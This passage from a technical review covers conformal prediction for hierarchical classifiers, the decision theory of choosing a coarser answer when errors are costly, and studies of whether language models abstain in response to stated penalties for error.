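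*Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024) fixes the maximum number of nodes, m, in advance. Among answers that use at most m nodes and whose total confidence meets a given threshold, the method finds the one with the fewest leaves. The nodes can be groupings other than taxonomy categories, such as the intervals of years used in one test. In that test, the language model Llama-3.1-70B answered questions whose answers lay between 1970 and 2020, and it was right about a third of the time. One question was when 7 Lincoln Square was completed, and the correct answer was 1979. Standard conformal prediction gave six separate years, 1979, 1997, 2007, 2016, 2017 and 2019. With a tolerated error of 10 percent, the paper's method gave 1979–2019 when limited to one interval, and 1979, 1997, 2007 and 2015–2019 when allowed four. With a tolerated error of 20 percent, the single interval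 was 1987–2020, which misses the true year.

Den Hengst and colleagues compared these methods on ImageNet, using a classifier that was right 79 percent of the time and a target of 98 percent:

| Method | Coverage | Nodes in answer | Leaves in answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal set | 98.1% | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Lowest single node containing that set | 98.1% | 1.0 | 344.7 |
| Conformal structured prediction | 98.5% | 5.0 | 269.8 |
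| Hierarchical conformal classification | 98.8% | 3.7 | 85.9 |

Their own method shortened the list from eleven names to about four, but the answer covered almost eight times as many classes. The number of classes covered varied widely from image to image, so a minority of very broad answers probably accounts for much of the average. ImageNet had too many possible cuts to search them all, so the method used only one per level of the hierarchy.

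On a collection of music clips in ten genres, with a target of 90 percent, the hierarchical answer averaged 1.3 nodes and 4.6 leaves, while the standard set averaged 3.3 genres. Den Hengst and colleagues judged 500 random examples themselves and preferred the hierarchical answer to the standard set in 71 percent of cases for ImageNet and 57 percent for a text collection. They acknowledge the bias in rating their own method.

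### Calibrating the threshold for Climbing

Goren and colleagues coarsen without a prediction set by applying the conformal argument directly to the threshold of a rule such as Climbing. For each calibration example, they find the lowest threshold that makes the rule's answer correct. In the five-class example, this threshold is 0 if the true class is a1, because the most likely leaf is already right. If the true class is a2, the threshold must be just above 0.35, so that the answer moves up to A. If it is b1, the threshold must be just above 0.45, so that the answer moves up to the root. They sort these thresholds and take the k-th smallest, with the same k as before.

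The proof is also the same. By exchangeability, the new example's lowest safe threshold is no higher than the chosen one with probability at least 1 − α. Because Climbing is monotone in correctness, the chosen threshold is then safe for the new example too. Max-Coverage is monotone only for thresholds above 0.5, so a search using that rule would have to stay above 0.5.

The promised accuracy is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. If no two thresholds are equal, the accuracy from a given calibration set follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For a target of 90 percent, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 99 examples and 0.4 points with 5,000. Goren and colleagues use this distribution to calculate how many examples a user needs for a given margin of error.

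They tested the method against DARTS on 1,115 ImageNet classifiers, each with 1,000 random calibration sets of 5,000 images:

| Target accuracy | Accuracy error, DARTS | Accuracy error, quantile method | Retained information, DARTS | Retained information, quantile method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.73 points | 0.02 points | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.69 points | 0.02 points | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.63 points | 0.02 points | 0.22 | 0.40 |

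An error of 0.63 points is serious at a 99 percent target, which allows only 1 percent of answers to be wrong. With one classifier, a ResNet-152, and a 95 percent target, DARTS returned the root for every image. The pattern was similar for six classifiers of species photographs. At a 99 percent target, the quantile method retained 0.69 of the information and DARTS retained 0.39.

The reported error of 0.02 is too small for a typical run, however. At a 99 percent target, the Beta distribution implies that a single calibration set of 5,000 images misses by about 0.1 points, so the reported error must come from averaging over many sets. Both methods overshoot low targets. At a 70 percent target, the quantile method missed by 10.8 points and DARTS by 14.5, mainly because most of the classifiers were more than 70 percent accurate even when they always named a leaf.

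### Conformal risk control

So far an answer has been either right or wrong. A user may care more about some errors than others, for instance because confusing two breeds of dog is less serious than confusing a dog with a snake. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the guarantee to any bounded loss that never rises as answers become more cautious. If the loss is at most 1, their method picks the least cautious setting for which

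(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new example. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the total calibration loss may be at most 9. If each error has a loss of 1, that means at most nine errors, which is the same rule as in split conformal prediction.

The proof starts with a setting chosen as if the new example's loss were already known, so that the average loss over all 100 examples is at most 0.1. Each of the 100 is equally likely to be the new one, so the new example's expected loss at that setting is also at most 0.1. The setting actually used is at least as cautious, because it is chosen on the assumption that the new example has the largest possible loss. Extra caution never raises the loss, so the same bound holds for this setting.

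One of their demonstrations uses the ImageNet hierarchy and a method that is in effect Climbing. The loss is the number of steps from the answer up to the nearest node that contains the truth, scaled to be at most 1. In the five-class tree, the loss for answering a1 would be 0.5 if the truth is a2 and 1 if the truth is b1. The budget of 9 would then allow nine errors between groups or eighteen within them.

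In Goren and colleagues' tests, conformal risk control missed the target accuracy by far more than DARTS or the quantile method. This is probably because it limited the average distance in the tree, which does not determine how many answers are wrong. With Climbing and a loss of 1 for every error, it would choose the same threshold as the quantile method.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves any valid conformal risk controller.

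### When more caution can raise the risk

Some risks do not fall steadily as answers get coarser, including an important one, the share of wrong answers among those that name a leaf. Suppose three answers name a leaf, with confidences of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95, and only the last is wrong. At a threshold of 0.75, one in three is wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.82 removes a correct answer, so one in two is wrong, and at 0.90 only the wrong answer is left. Conformal structured prediction has a similar problem. With m = 1 it is the same as Max-Coverage, so a higher threshold can move the answer to a branch that does not contain the true label.

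Conformal risk control can fail badly when the loss is not monotone. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed losses for which the true risk comes arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever the target. One repair is to replace the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but it selects settings that are far too cautious unless the original loss was close to monotone.

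The alternative is *Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), which treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test:

1. For each threshold, assume that its true risk is above α.
2. Calculate a p-value, a bound on the probability of a calibration result at least this good if that assumption were true.
3. Keep the thresholds that pass, with a correction for having tested many of them.

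With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that survives has a risk of at most α. The user can then pick the one that gives the most specific answers.

With 99 calibration examples, α = 0.1 and a loss of 1 for each error, the p-value can be computed from the binomial distribution. If the true error rate were 10 percent, five or fewer errors would occur about 6 percent of the time, and six or fewer about 12 percent of the time. With δ = 0.1, a threshold therefore passes with up to five errors. Split conformal prediction allows nine, but it bounds the error rate only on average over calibration sets, while this test bounds it for at least 90 percent of them.

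The choice of correction for multiple tests makes a large difference. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, so with 100 thresholds, each would need a p-value of at most 0.001 and could have only one error. Fixed sequence testing can use the full δ for each test because it tests thresholds in an order chosen beforehand, usually from most to least cautious, and stops at the first failure.

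Zhang and colleagues use two versions of this kind of sequential test, one with a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets and one with a guarantee that holds on average. As they state it, the average version allows ten misses in 99 calibration examples instead of nine, so its coverage at that size could be 89 percent instead of 90. This gap shrinks as the calibration set grows.

Testing from the cautious end does not work well for accuracy among leaf answers, because the strictest thresholds leave too few of them to prove anything. Even if every leaf answer is correct, it takes 22 of them to show, with δ = 0.1, that fewer than 10 percent are wrong. Starting the sequence at several points helps, but requires dividing δ among them.

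More recent work extends conformal risk control to non-monotonic risks, but with a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the amount by which the risk can exceed its target depends on how much the risk changes when one example is added to or removed from the calibration set. When the risk is based on accuracy among the answers given, the threshold should move little if the classifier ranks its answers well. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also gives explicit limits on the excess for bounded losses.

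### What the guarantees leave out

None of these methods guarantees that a particular answer is 90 percent likely to be correct. Conformal coverage is marginal, meaning it averages over all cases. Suppose a hospital classifies 1,000 scans, 900 of adults and 100 of children. If the answers are correct for 855 adults and 45 children, the hospital has met its 90 percent target, even though more than half of the answers for children are wrong.

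Conditional coverage is a stronger guarantee that would hold for every possible input. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee it for an arbitrary continuous distribution. However, coverage can be guaranteed for a few groups fixed in advance. For example, a hospital could calibrate separately on adults and children if it has enough labelled scans of each and knows which group a new patient belongs to.

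The average also includes answers at every level of detail. Broad answers are rarely wrong, and the root never is, so they can offset frequent errors among the specific ones. With a target of 90 percent accuracy on ImageNet, DARTS gave a leaf answer for only 28 percent of the images. If all its errors were among those, more than a third of the leaf answers were wrong. A user who acts only on specific answers needs a separate guarantee for them, and Learn then Test can control both their error rate and the overall one.

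## How should the level of detail depend on the stakes?

The guarantees described so far hold for an error rate that the user must choose, such as 10 percent or 1 percent. The right choice depends on how much harm an error does and how useful a correct answer is, and both vary with the use. For example, a wrong birth date matters less in a pub quiz than on a visa application.

### Chow's rule

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best policy for a system that can only answer or refuse. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) restates this policy in terms of losses, with the classifier refusing whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from refusing. If an error has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of d, an answer with confidence p has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when p is above 1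 − d. A hospital that considers one misdiagnosis as bad as ten referrals to a specialist has d = 0.1 and should require 90 percent confidence.

The rule assumes that all correct answers are equally valuable. Coarsening needs a version in which a vaguer answer is worth less.

### The expected value of a coarser answer

Suppose a correct answer at some level of detail is worth g, an error costs c, and silence is worth 0. An answer with confidence p then has an expected value of

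p × g − (1 − p) × c = p(g + c) − c

The final −c is the same at every level, so the coarser of two answers is better when

p_coarse(g_coarse + c) > p_fine(g_fine + c)

Giving no answer is better than giving any answer when p(g + c) is below c at every level of detail. DARTS, the algorithm that trades accuracy against information, maximises p(g + λ), with λ in place of c. So when it searches for the λ that meets an accuracy target, it is looking for the penalty for error that would justify that target.

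A birth date shows how the best answer changes. Suppose a system is 60 percent sure of the day, 70 percent of the month, 90 percent of the year, 97 percent of the decade and 99.5 percent of the century. The worth of each answer comes from the logarithmic measure of retained information, with a window of 1,000 years. The last four columns give the expected value for four costs of error:

| Answer | Confidence | Worth | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 5 | c = 20 |
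|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.40 | −7.40 |
| Month | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.21 | −0.99 | −5.49 |
| Year | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.01 | −1.51 |
| Decade | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Century | 0.995 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

When errors carry no penalty, the best answer is the day. It is the year when the penalty c is 1, the decade when c is 5 and the century when c is 20. The best answer changes at penalties of about 0.4, 2 and 7, and above 36 the system should give no answer. The month is never the best answer because it gives up more than a quarter of the value for only 10 more points of confidence.

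In this model, each unit added to c, the penalty for a wrong answer, lowers an answer's expected value by 1 − p, its chance of being wrong. Higher stakes therefore favour coarser answers, which are less likely to be wrong and so lose less value.

An answer is worth giving when confidence in it exceeds c/(g + c). This threshold rises as the answer gets vaguer, because a vague answer earns too little to justify much risk. At c = 5, it is 0.83 for the day, 0.90 for the year and 0.97 for the century. Climbing only approximates this rule because it applies the same threshold at every level. With a threshold of 0.9, it would give the year, which at c = 5 is slightly worse than giving no answer.

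High stakes also make the decision more sensitive to small errors in the confidences. At c = 20, the century is worth giving only if its true chance of being right is above 99.1 percent. If the system's confidence is 99.5 percent but the true chance is 98 percent, the expected value drops from 0.08 to −0.22. Telling those two frequencies apart takes several hundred labelled examples.

These results also depend on using logarithmic worths. An astrologer who can use only the exact day should get the day up to c = 1.5 and no answer above that. An editor who sorts biographies by century should get the century even when errors carry no penalty.

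### When no single action suits the whole class

Giving coarser answers when the stakes are higher can fail even if the confidences are perfectly calibrated. The mushroom genus *Amanita* contains both the edible Caesar's mushroom and the deadly death cap. Suppose an identification app knows 1,000 species, ten of them in this genus. For one photograph, it is 80 percent sure of Caesar's mushroom and 99 percent sure of *Amanita*. Naming the genus retains 0.67 of the information in naming the species, so at c = 20 the formula gives the genus a value of 0.46 and the species −3.2. The app should apparently answer "*Amanita*".

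But a forager who hears "*Amanita*" still cannot eat the mushroom, and would also have left it in the ground if given no answer. The genus name is almost certainly correct, but it doesn't change what the forager does, so its value for this decision is 0 rather than 0.67.

The right level of detail depends on whether one action suits every member of the class. "Malignant" was useful in the brain-scan example because all three subtypes needed urgent attention. Plaud and colleagues describe a doctor who cannot tell apart two cancers that need different treatments. A general diagnosis of cancer may then be the best answer, but their example depends on a general treatment that works for both. Without one, higher stakes make it more important to know the type of cancer, and the doctor should order another test.

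Classes that call for the same action may also be far apart in the taxonomy. Suppose the app cannot decide between the death cap and the deadly webcap. The lowest group that contains both is an order that also includes the button mushroom, so answering with the order would lose the warning. Answering "death cap or deadly webcap", or just "deadly", would keep it.

### A floor under the outcome

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, start from the action instead of the label. Their decision-maker wants a floor under the outcome that holds with high probability. If u(a, y) is the utility of action a when the truth is y, the aim is to choose an action a(x) and a floor ν(x) for each input x so that

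Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α

and the average floor is as high as possible. In finance this kind of floor is called value at risk.

They illustrate it with chest X-rays, using a table of utilities that they built with the help of AI:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
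| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the decision-maker knows only a prediction set that contains the truth with probability 1 − α. Assuming α is below 0.5, Kiyani and colleagues prove that the max-min rule is the best policy against the least favourable distribution of cases consistent with that guarantee. The rule is to take the action whose worst outcome within the set is best. For the set {pneumonia, COVID-19}, the lowest utility is 0 for no action, 3 for antibiotics, 3 for quarantine and 7 for additional testing. Under the rule, the doctor orders more tests and gets a utility of at least 7 if the truth is in the set.

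A set does not show which of its members is likelier, but their main theorem is that this decision-maker loses nothing by using one, provided the set suits the utilities. Such a set can be built from the best possible action for an input and the floor that goes with it. It contains every label for which the action does at least as well as the floor. The true label is in the set exactly when the outcome meets the floor, so the set has the required coverage. Applying the max-min rule to the set guarantees a floor at least as high. The ideal set therefore consists of the labels that one action suits well enough. "*Amanita*" failed this condition, and an ordinary conformal set may fail it too, because it is built from confidences alone.

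Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, builds such sets from a classifier's estimated probabilities and adjusts them on a calibration set. Kiyani and colleagues compared it with a method that calibrates the classifier and then maximises expected utility, which took no action in more than 60 percent of COVID-19 cases. With α = 0.02, Risk-Averse Calibration reduced this to below 10 percent while lowering average utility by less than 5 percent. In a second test, on film recommendations with α = 0.05, it recommended 75 percent fewer films that the user would have rated 1 or 2 out of 5, but average utility fell by 15 percent.

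### Floors compared with expected utility

Calculating expected utility requires the probability of each diagnosis, not just the set of possible diagnoses. Suppose a patient is either healthy or has COVID-19. If the chance of COVID-19 is 10 percent, doing nothing has an expected utility of 9.0 and additional testing has 4.4. If the chance is 90 percent, quarantine is best, at 9.2. The set is {normal, COVID-19} in both cases, so the max-min rule selects additional testing each time, with a worst-case utility of 4. Kiyani and colleagues cite the corresponding result for expected utility, that when forecasts are calibrated, no policy based on them does better on average than acting as if they were true.

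The expected-utility method left so many COVID-19 patients untreated partly because of the utilities in the table. With these utilities, doing nothing for such a patient is better than testing until the chance of COVID-19 passes 43 percent. If a missed case scored −100 instead of 0, doing nothing would have an expected utility of −1 at a 10 percent chance, and the same method would order tests. A supporter of expected utility can therefore object that the utilities were at fault. The max-min rule is less sensitive to them because it needs only a ranking of the outcomes to choose an action for a given set.

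Maximizing a guaranteed floor can also be less cautious than maximizing expected utility. The floor holds with probability 1 − α, and it doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes are in the remaining cases. Suppose the app is 99 percent sure that a mushroom is an edible Caesar's mushroom, and the other 1 percent is death cap. A meal is worth 1, a poisoning −1,000 and leaving the mushroom 0. With α = 0.02, the set {Caesar's mushroom} has enough coverage for this case, so the max-min choice is to eat it, even though the expected utility of eating it is about −9. For rare catastrophes, α has to be smaller than the probability of the catastrophe, or the decision has to take the expected loss into account directly.

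### Scoring a set by its size

When nobody knows the utilities of the actions, people often score a set by its size instead. Ha (1997) extended Chow's trade-off this way. A classifier that cannot decide rejects only the least likely classes and returns the rest, trading off the error rate against the average number of classes returned. Adding a class lowers the chance of error by that class's probability, so if each extra class carries a penalty of d, the classifier should include every class with a probability above d.

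Discounted accuracy, a simpler score, gives a set of k classes 1/k if it contains the truth and 0 if not. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá pointed out in 2012 that when two classes are equally likely, a system that always returns both has the same average score as one that picks between them at random. The first earns 0.5 every time, while the second earns 1 or 0. A risk-averse user would prefer the first, so the three researchers proposed passing the discounted accuracy through a curve that gives a pair containing the truth more than 0.5. Two common versions give it 0.65 and 0.80.

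If the two most likely classes have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the single best guess has an expected score of 0.50. The pair has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 under plain discounting, 0.52 under the milder curve and 0.64 under the more generous one. Under plain discounting, a pair can never score higher than the better of its two guesses, so any reward for caution comes from the curve. These scores have the same weakness as retained information. "Death cap or deadly webcap" and "death cap or Caesar's mushroom" earn the same score because both contain two species, but only the first is enough to decide whether to eat the mushroom.

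### Do language models respond to stated penalties?

A user can tell a language model in the prompt how serious an error would be. Researchers have mostly tested this by letting the model abstain, which is the extreme case of coarsening, so the results show whether models respond to stakes but not whether they choose the right level of detail.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models guess because most tests score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, so guessing can only raise the score. Such tests also give no credit to an answer that leaves out a doubtful detail.

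They propose stating a confidence target t in the question. A correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. This is the earlier formula with g = 1 and c = t/(1 − t), so the expected score of an answer is (p − t)/(1 − t). A model should therefore answer exactly when its confidence is above t.

In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more as the target rose. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by abstaining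 every time.

Other tests found that models responded even less to penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models on questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure. The models almost never abstained, and their error rates hardly changed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models kept answering nearly every question even when the penalty called for widespread abstention.

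The way a prompt presents abstention can matter more than the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. *I-CALM* (2026) gave GPT-5 mini a payoff of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and 41.8 percent of its answers were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 left the error rate almost unchanged at 42.5 percent, while raising the reward for abstaining to 40 lowered it to 28.5 percent. Even then, the model's behavior was far from optimal, because abstaining on every question would have earned the most.

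*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the target from the effect of the reply instructions in twelve versions of four small open models. With a target of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. A test with only one target would have made these models look very responsive to it.

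Poor self-knowledge does not fully explain this. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They still averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the target. Models can also be too cautious. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o abstained more as the target rose, but according to Moon it already abstained on 47 percent of questions at a target of 10 percent. The questions had four options, so even a blind guess would have had a 25 percent chance of being correct.

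The leading models in these tests date from 2025, and most of the later work used small open models. It is still unclear how well the strongest models of late 2026 follow a stated penalty.

### Training a model to follow the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into training instead. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, rewards a correct answer with 1, "I don't know" with 0 and an error with −λ, so abstaining pays when confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). They trained a separate copy of a small model for each penalty on competition mathematics. As λ rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4 to 2.75 percent of questions, and abstention rose from almost nothing to 34 percent. Their figures imply the following average scores:

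| Penalty in training | Wrong answers | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 6.25% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.75% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

No copy of the model is best for every user, and the one trained for high stakes does worst when errors do little harm. Very high penalties for errors can also make a model useless. On logic puzzles, a copy trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain every time.

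Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to adapt to a penalty in the prompt, which would be more convenient than using a set of specialists. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for the specialists. They suggested that training treats a varying penalty partly as noise.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier failure of this kind to the training algorithm. The algorithm generates several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers are right and four are wrong. With a confidence target of 0.5, the rewards are 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. With a target of 0.9, they are 1 and −9. After the subtraction and division, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the larger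 penalty has no effect. The paper's method removes the division and scales down the largest penalties gradually during training to keep them from dominating.

As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68 to 81 percent. One model can therefore learn to respond to a stated target, though this one fell well short of the 90 percent target.

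Such training can be fragile. Moon trained a model with targets of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at 0.3, even though 0.3 is more lenient. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at a target of 0.75 from 1 percent to more than 90 percent.

Alternatively, the model can supply an answer, a separate step can estimate the chance that it is correct, and ordinary software can release the answer only if that estimate meets the target. Raising the target then can't increase the number of answers released. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used trivia questions to compare this method with putting the target in the prompt, and averaged the results over targets of 0.65 and 0.85. With the target in the prompt, their model answered 79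 percent of the questions and got 43 percent of those wrong. A separately trained selector released answers to 31 percent of the questions, and 14.5 percent of those answers were wrong.

The selector did not transfer well to another collection of questions, where it still scored slightly below always abstaining. Moon found a similar problem with a threshold calibrated on one collection and applied to another. An external rule follows the stated stakes exactly, but it needs confidences that are accurate for the questions users ask. To choose a level of detail, it would need an accurate confidence for every level.

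### Who should set the costs?

Most users never say how bad an error would be. Kalai and colleagues note that people rarely put a confidence threshold in a prompt, and that the seriousness of an error depends on the setting: inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than inventing the capacity of a lift. They also point out that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive c fits that ranking, so in the birth-date example the guidelines would allow a model to give the day, the year, the decade, the century or no answer.

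A developer who picks one level of detail for everybody can give every user the wrong one. Suppose 19 users in 20 lose nothing from a wrong birth date and the other loses 20. Expected value is linear in the loss c, so the best single answer is the one that suits the average loss, which is 1. That answer is the year, with an average value of 0.39. But the 19 would have preferred the day and the other user the century, and giving each their preferred answer would raise the average value to 0.57. The calculation also assumes that one person's loss can be compared with another's, which the users may not accept.

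A system could give answers at several levels of detail with its confidence in each, such as "1879 (90 percent), 1870s (97 percent)", and let users choose among them based on their own stakes. Calibrated probabilities serve every user who maximises expected utility, whatever their utilities. Kiyani and colleagues construct sets that depend on one person's utilities, and in 2025 they left open whether a single method could serve many risk-averse users at once.

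If a system has to give one answer, it makes sense to let users set the penalty for error and to provide a default for those who don't. The case for leaving this to users is weaker when other people bear the consequences. A forager cooking for guests may accept a 1 percent risk that the guests would refuse, and a patient who avoids quarantine can infect others. In such cases the developer or a regulator has reason to set a minimum penalty, which users could raise but not lower.

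## When is the coarser answer no more reliable?

A higher penalty for error makes a system retreat more often, but retreating helps only if the broader answer is more likely to be right. A parent class is never less probable than the leaf below it, but it can be equally wrong. Suppose a classifier names the right leaf in a share *a* of cases, and a share *s* of its errors are confusions between classes with the same parent. If it always answered with the parent of its chosen leaf, its accuracy would be

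a + (1 − a) × s

If a classifier's fine-grained accuracy is 0.7, predicting the parent class instead raises accuracy to 0.97 if nine in ten errors fall within the correct parent class, and leaves it at 0.7 if none do. The classifier must also retreat on the right images, and it selects them using confidence scores that may be wrong.

### Errors that add up in the parent

A parent's confidence is the sum of its leaves' confidences, so their errors add up too. If a classifier overestimates the probability of each of 100 dog breeds by 0.002, it overestimates "dog" by 0.2, even though the error for any one breed is too small to notice. Errors in opposite directions cancel. A classifier might give "golden retriever" 0.80 and "Labrador" 0.15 when the true chances are 0.60 and 0.35. It is badly overconfident about the breed, but its total of 0.95 for the two retrievers is correct.

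The usual correction is temperature scaling, which Goren and colleagues apply to the leaves before adding them up. For a leaf i with a raw score of z(i) and a temperature of T, the scaled confidence is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / sum over all leaves j of exp(z(j)/T)

T is set to the value that maximizes the likelihood of the true labels on held-out examples. A value above 1 spreads the confidence more evenly. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of every confidence and rescales the results to add up to 1.

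Suppose an overconfident classifier gives 0.52 to a1, 0.04 to a2, 0.14 each to b1 and b2, and 0.16 to b3. At a threshold of 0.5, it answers a1. A temperature of 2 changes these confidences to 0.35, 0.10, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.19, the same as in the earlier five-class example. Climbing, which moves up from the most likely leaf, now goes to the root. The leaves are still in the same order, but group A has dropped from 0.56 to 0.45, so group B has overtaken it.

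Temperature scaling applies the same temperature T to every class, so it cannot correct a classifier that is overconfident about birds and underconfident about dogs. Because T is fitted to the leaf classes, the parent classes may still be miscalibrated, and their calibration needs a separate check if the broad answers will be relied on.

Training affects the confidences too. The CLIP models that reduced the area under Goren and colleagues' risk curve by more than 40 percent had a final layer trained on the ImageNet classes. Their median gain was almost double that of the next best methods, pretraining on a larger image collection and semi-supervised learning (which also uses unlabelled images). Knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate another's outputs, had a median gain of about 10 percent.

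Adding a head to an otherwise unchanged CLIP model improved the result by 45 percent on average. Goren and colleagues suspect that the head improves calibration or ranking, and the models with heads did rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably. More accurate classifiers also tend to have a smaller area, although the analysis suggests that accuracy does not explain all the gains from training.

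They also plotted expected calibration error against retained information for 1,115 classifiers. Climbing was nearly always better calibrated than plain refusal. Errors that cancel within a parent class would produce this result, but so would temperature scaling, which their definition of Climbing includes.

Some classifiers learn each level separately instead of adding up the probabilities of the finest classes, so they can give "maple" a high confidence and "tree" a low one. *A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2026) penalises such contradictions during training and lets the model assign belief to sets of classes that look alike. On wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist, this lowered the calibration error of the finer labels from 0.034 to about 0.009.

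### Lookalikes in distant branches

Good calibration cannot help much if the classifier's errors cross the main branches of the tree. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* reports how often they do. Its model sorts insects and arachnids, filmed by camera traps in German grassland, into 34 classes on five levels. For each class, the study gives the share of errors in which the wrong answer had the same parent as the right one:

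| True class | Correctly identified | Errors within the same parent |
|---|---|---|
| Black scavenger flies (Sepsidae) | 13% | 99% |
| Hoverflies (Syrphidae) | 75% | 51% |
| Wasps (Vespidae) | 72% | 2% |
| Ants (Formicidae) | 77% | 0% |
| Leaf beetles and relatives (Chrysomeloidea) | 0% | 3% |

Moving up one level would correct almost every error on the scavenger flies but almost none on the wasps. Hoverflies look like wasps but are flies, and the model mistook 9 percent of the wasp images for hoverflies. The three levels between "hoverfly" and "insect" are all groups of flies, so they are wrong for a wasp too. The model failed on the leaf beetles for a different reason. The data contained only four specimens, two for training and two for testing, and they looked so different that the model got all 351 test images wrong, usually by choosing something that was not a beetle.

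Accuracy by level, at a confidence threshold of 0.6, did not rise steadily towards the root:

| Level | Images | Answer rate | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (insect or arachnid) | 76,384 | 100% | 98.8% |
| 2 (orders, such as beetles) | 73,805 | 93.8% | 83.2% |
| 3 | 66,046 | 95.5% | 81.7% |
| 4 | 42,676 | 95.8% | 87.3% |
| 5 (finest) | 38,377 | 92.5% | 82.3% |

The orders were barely more reliable than the finest classes, but this comparison is skewed against the orders because the levels cover different images. Earwigs and moths, which were hard for the model to classify, have no labels at level 5, so they count only at the coarser levels. The share of errors in which the predicted and true classes have the same parent is better evidence of what retreating would achieve.

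Raising the confidence threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 increased accuracy at levels 2 to 5 from 80–87 percent to 85–92 percent, but reduced the answer rate from 93–98 percent to 77–89 percent. The confidences were still not calibrated, because at the worst level, answers given with more than 90 percent confidence were right only 85 percent of the time.

One remedy is to build the tree from the similarities the classifier has learned, so that wasps and hoverflies share a parent. *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (Chen, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2022) compared such a tree with two based on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The learned tree gave no apparent benefit. Leaf accuracy was 81.3 percent with the learned tree and 82.2 and 82.4 percent with the WordNet trees, and all three detected images of unknown classes about equally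 well. The paper did not compare how many errors stayed inside a parent, where a learned tree ought to help.

Even if a learned tree kept more errors within a parent group, its groups might be of little use. For example, "wasp or hoverfly" mixes animals that sting with animals that don't. Groups from a dictionary or a biological taxonomy are ones that people already have names for and know something about.

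### Species the classifier has never seen

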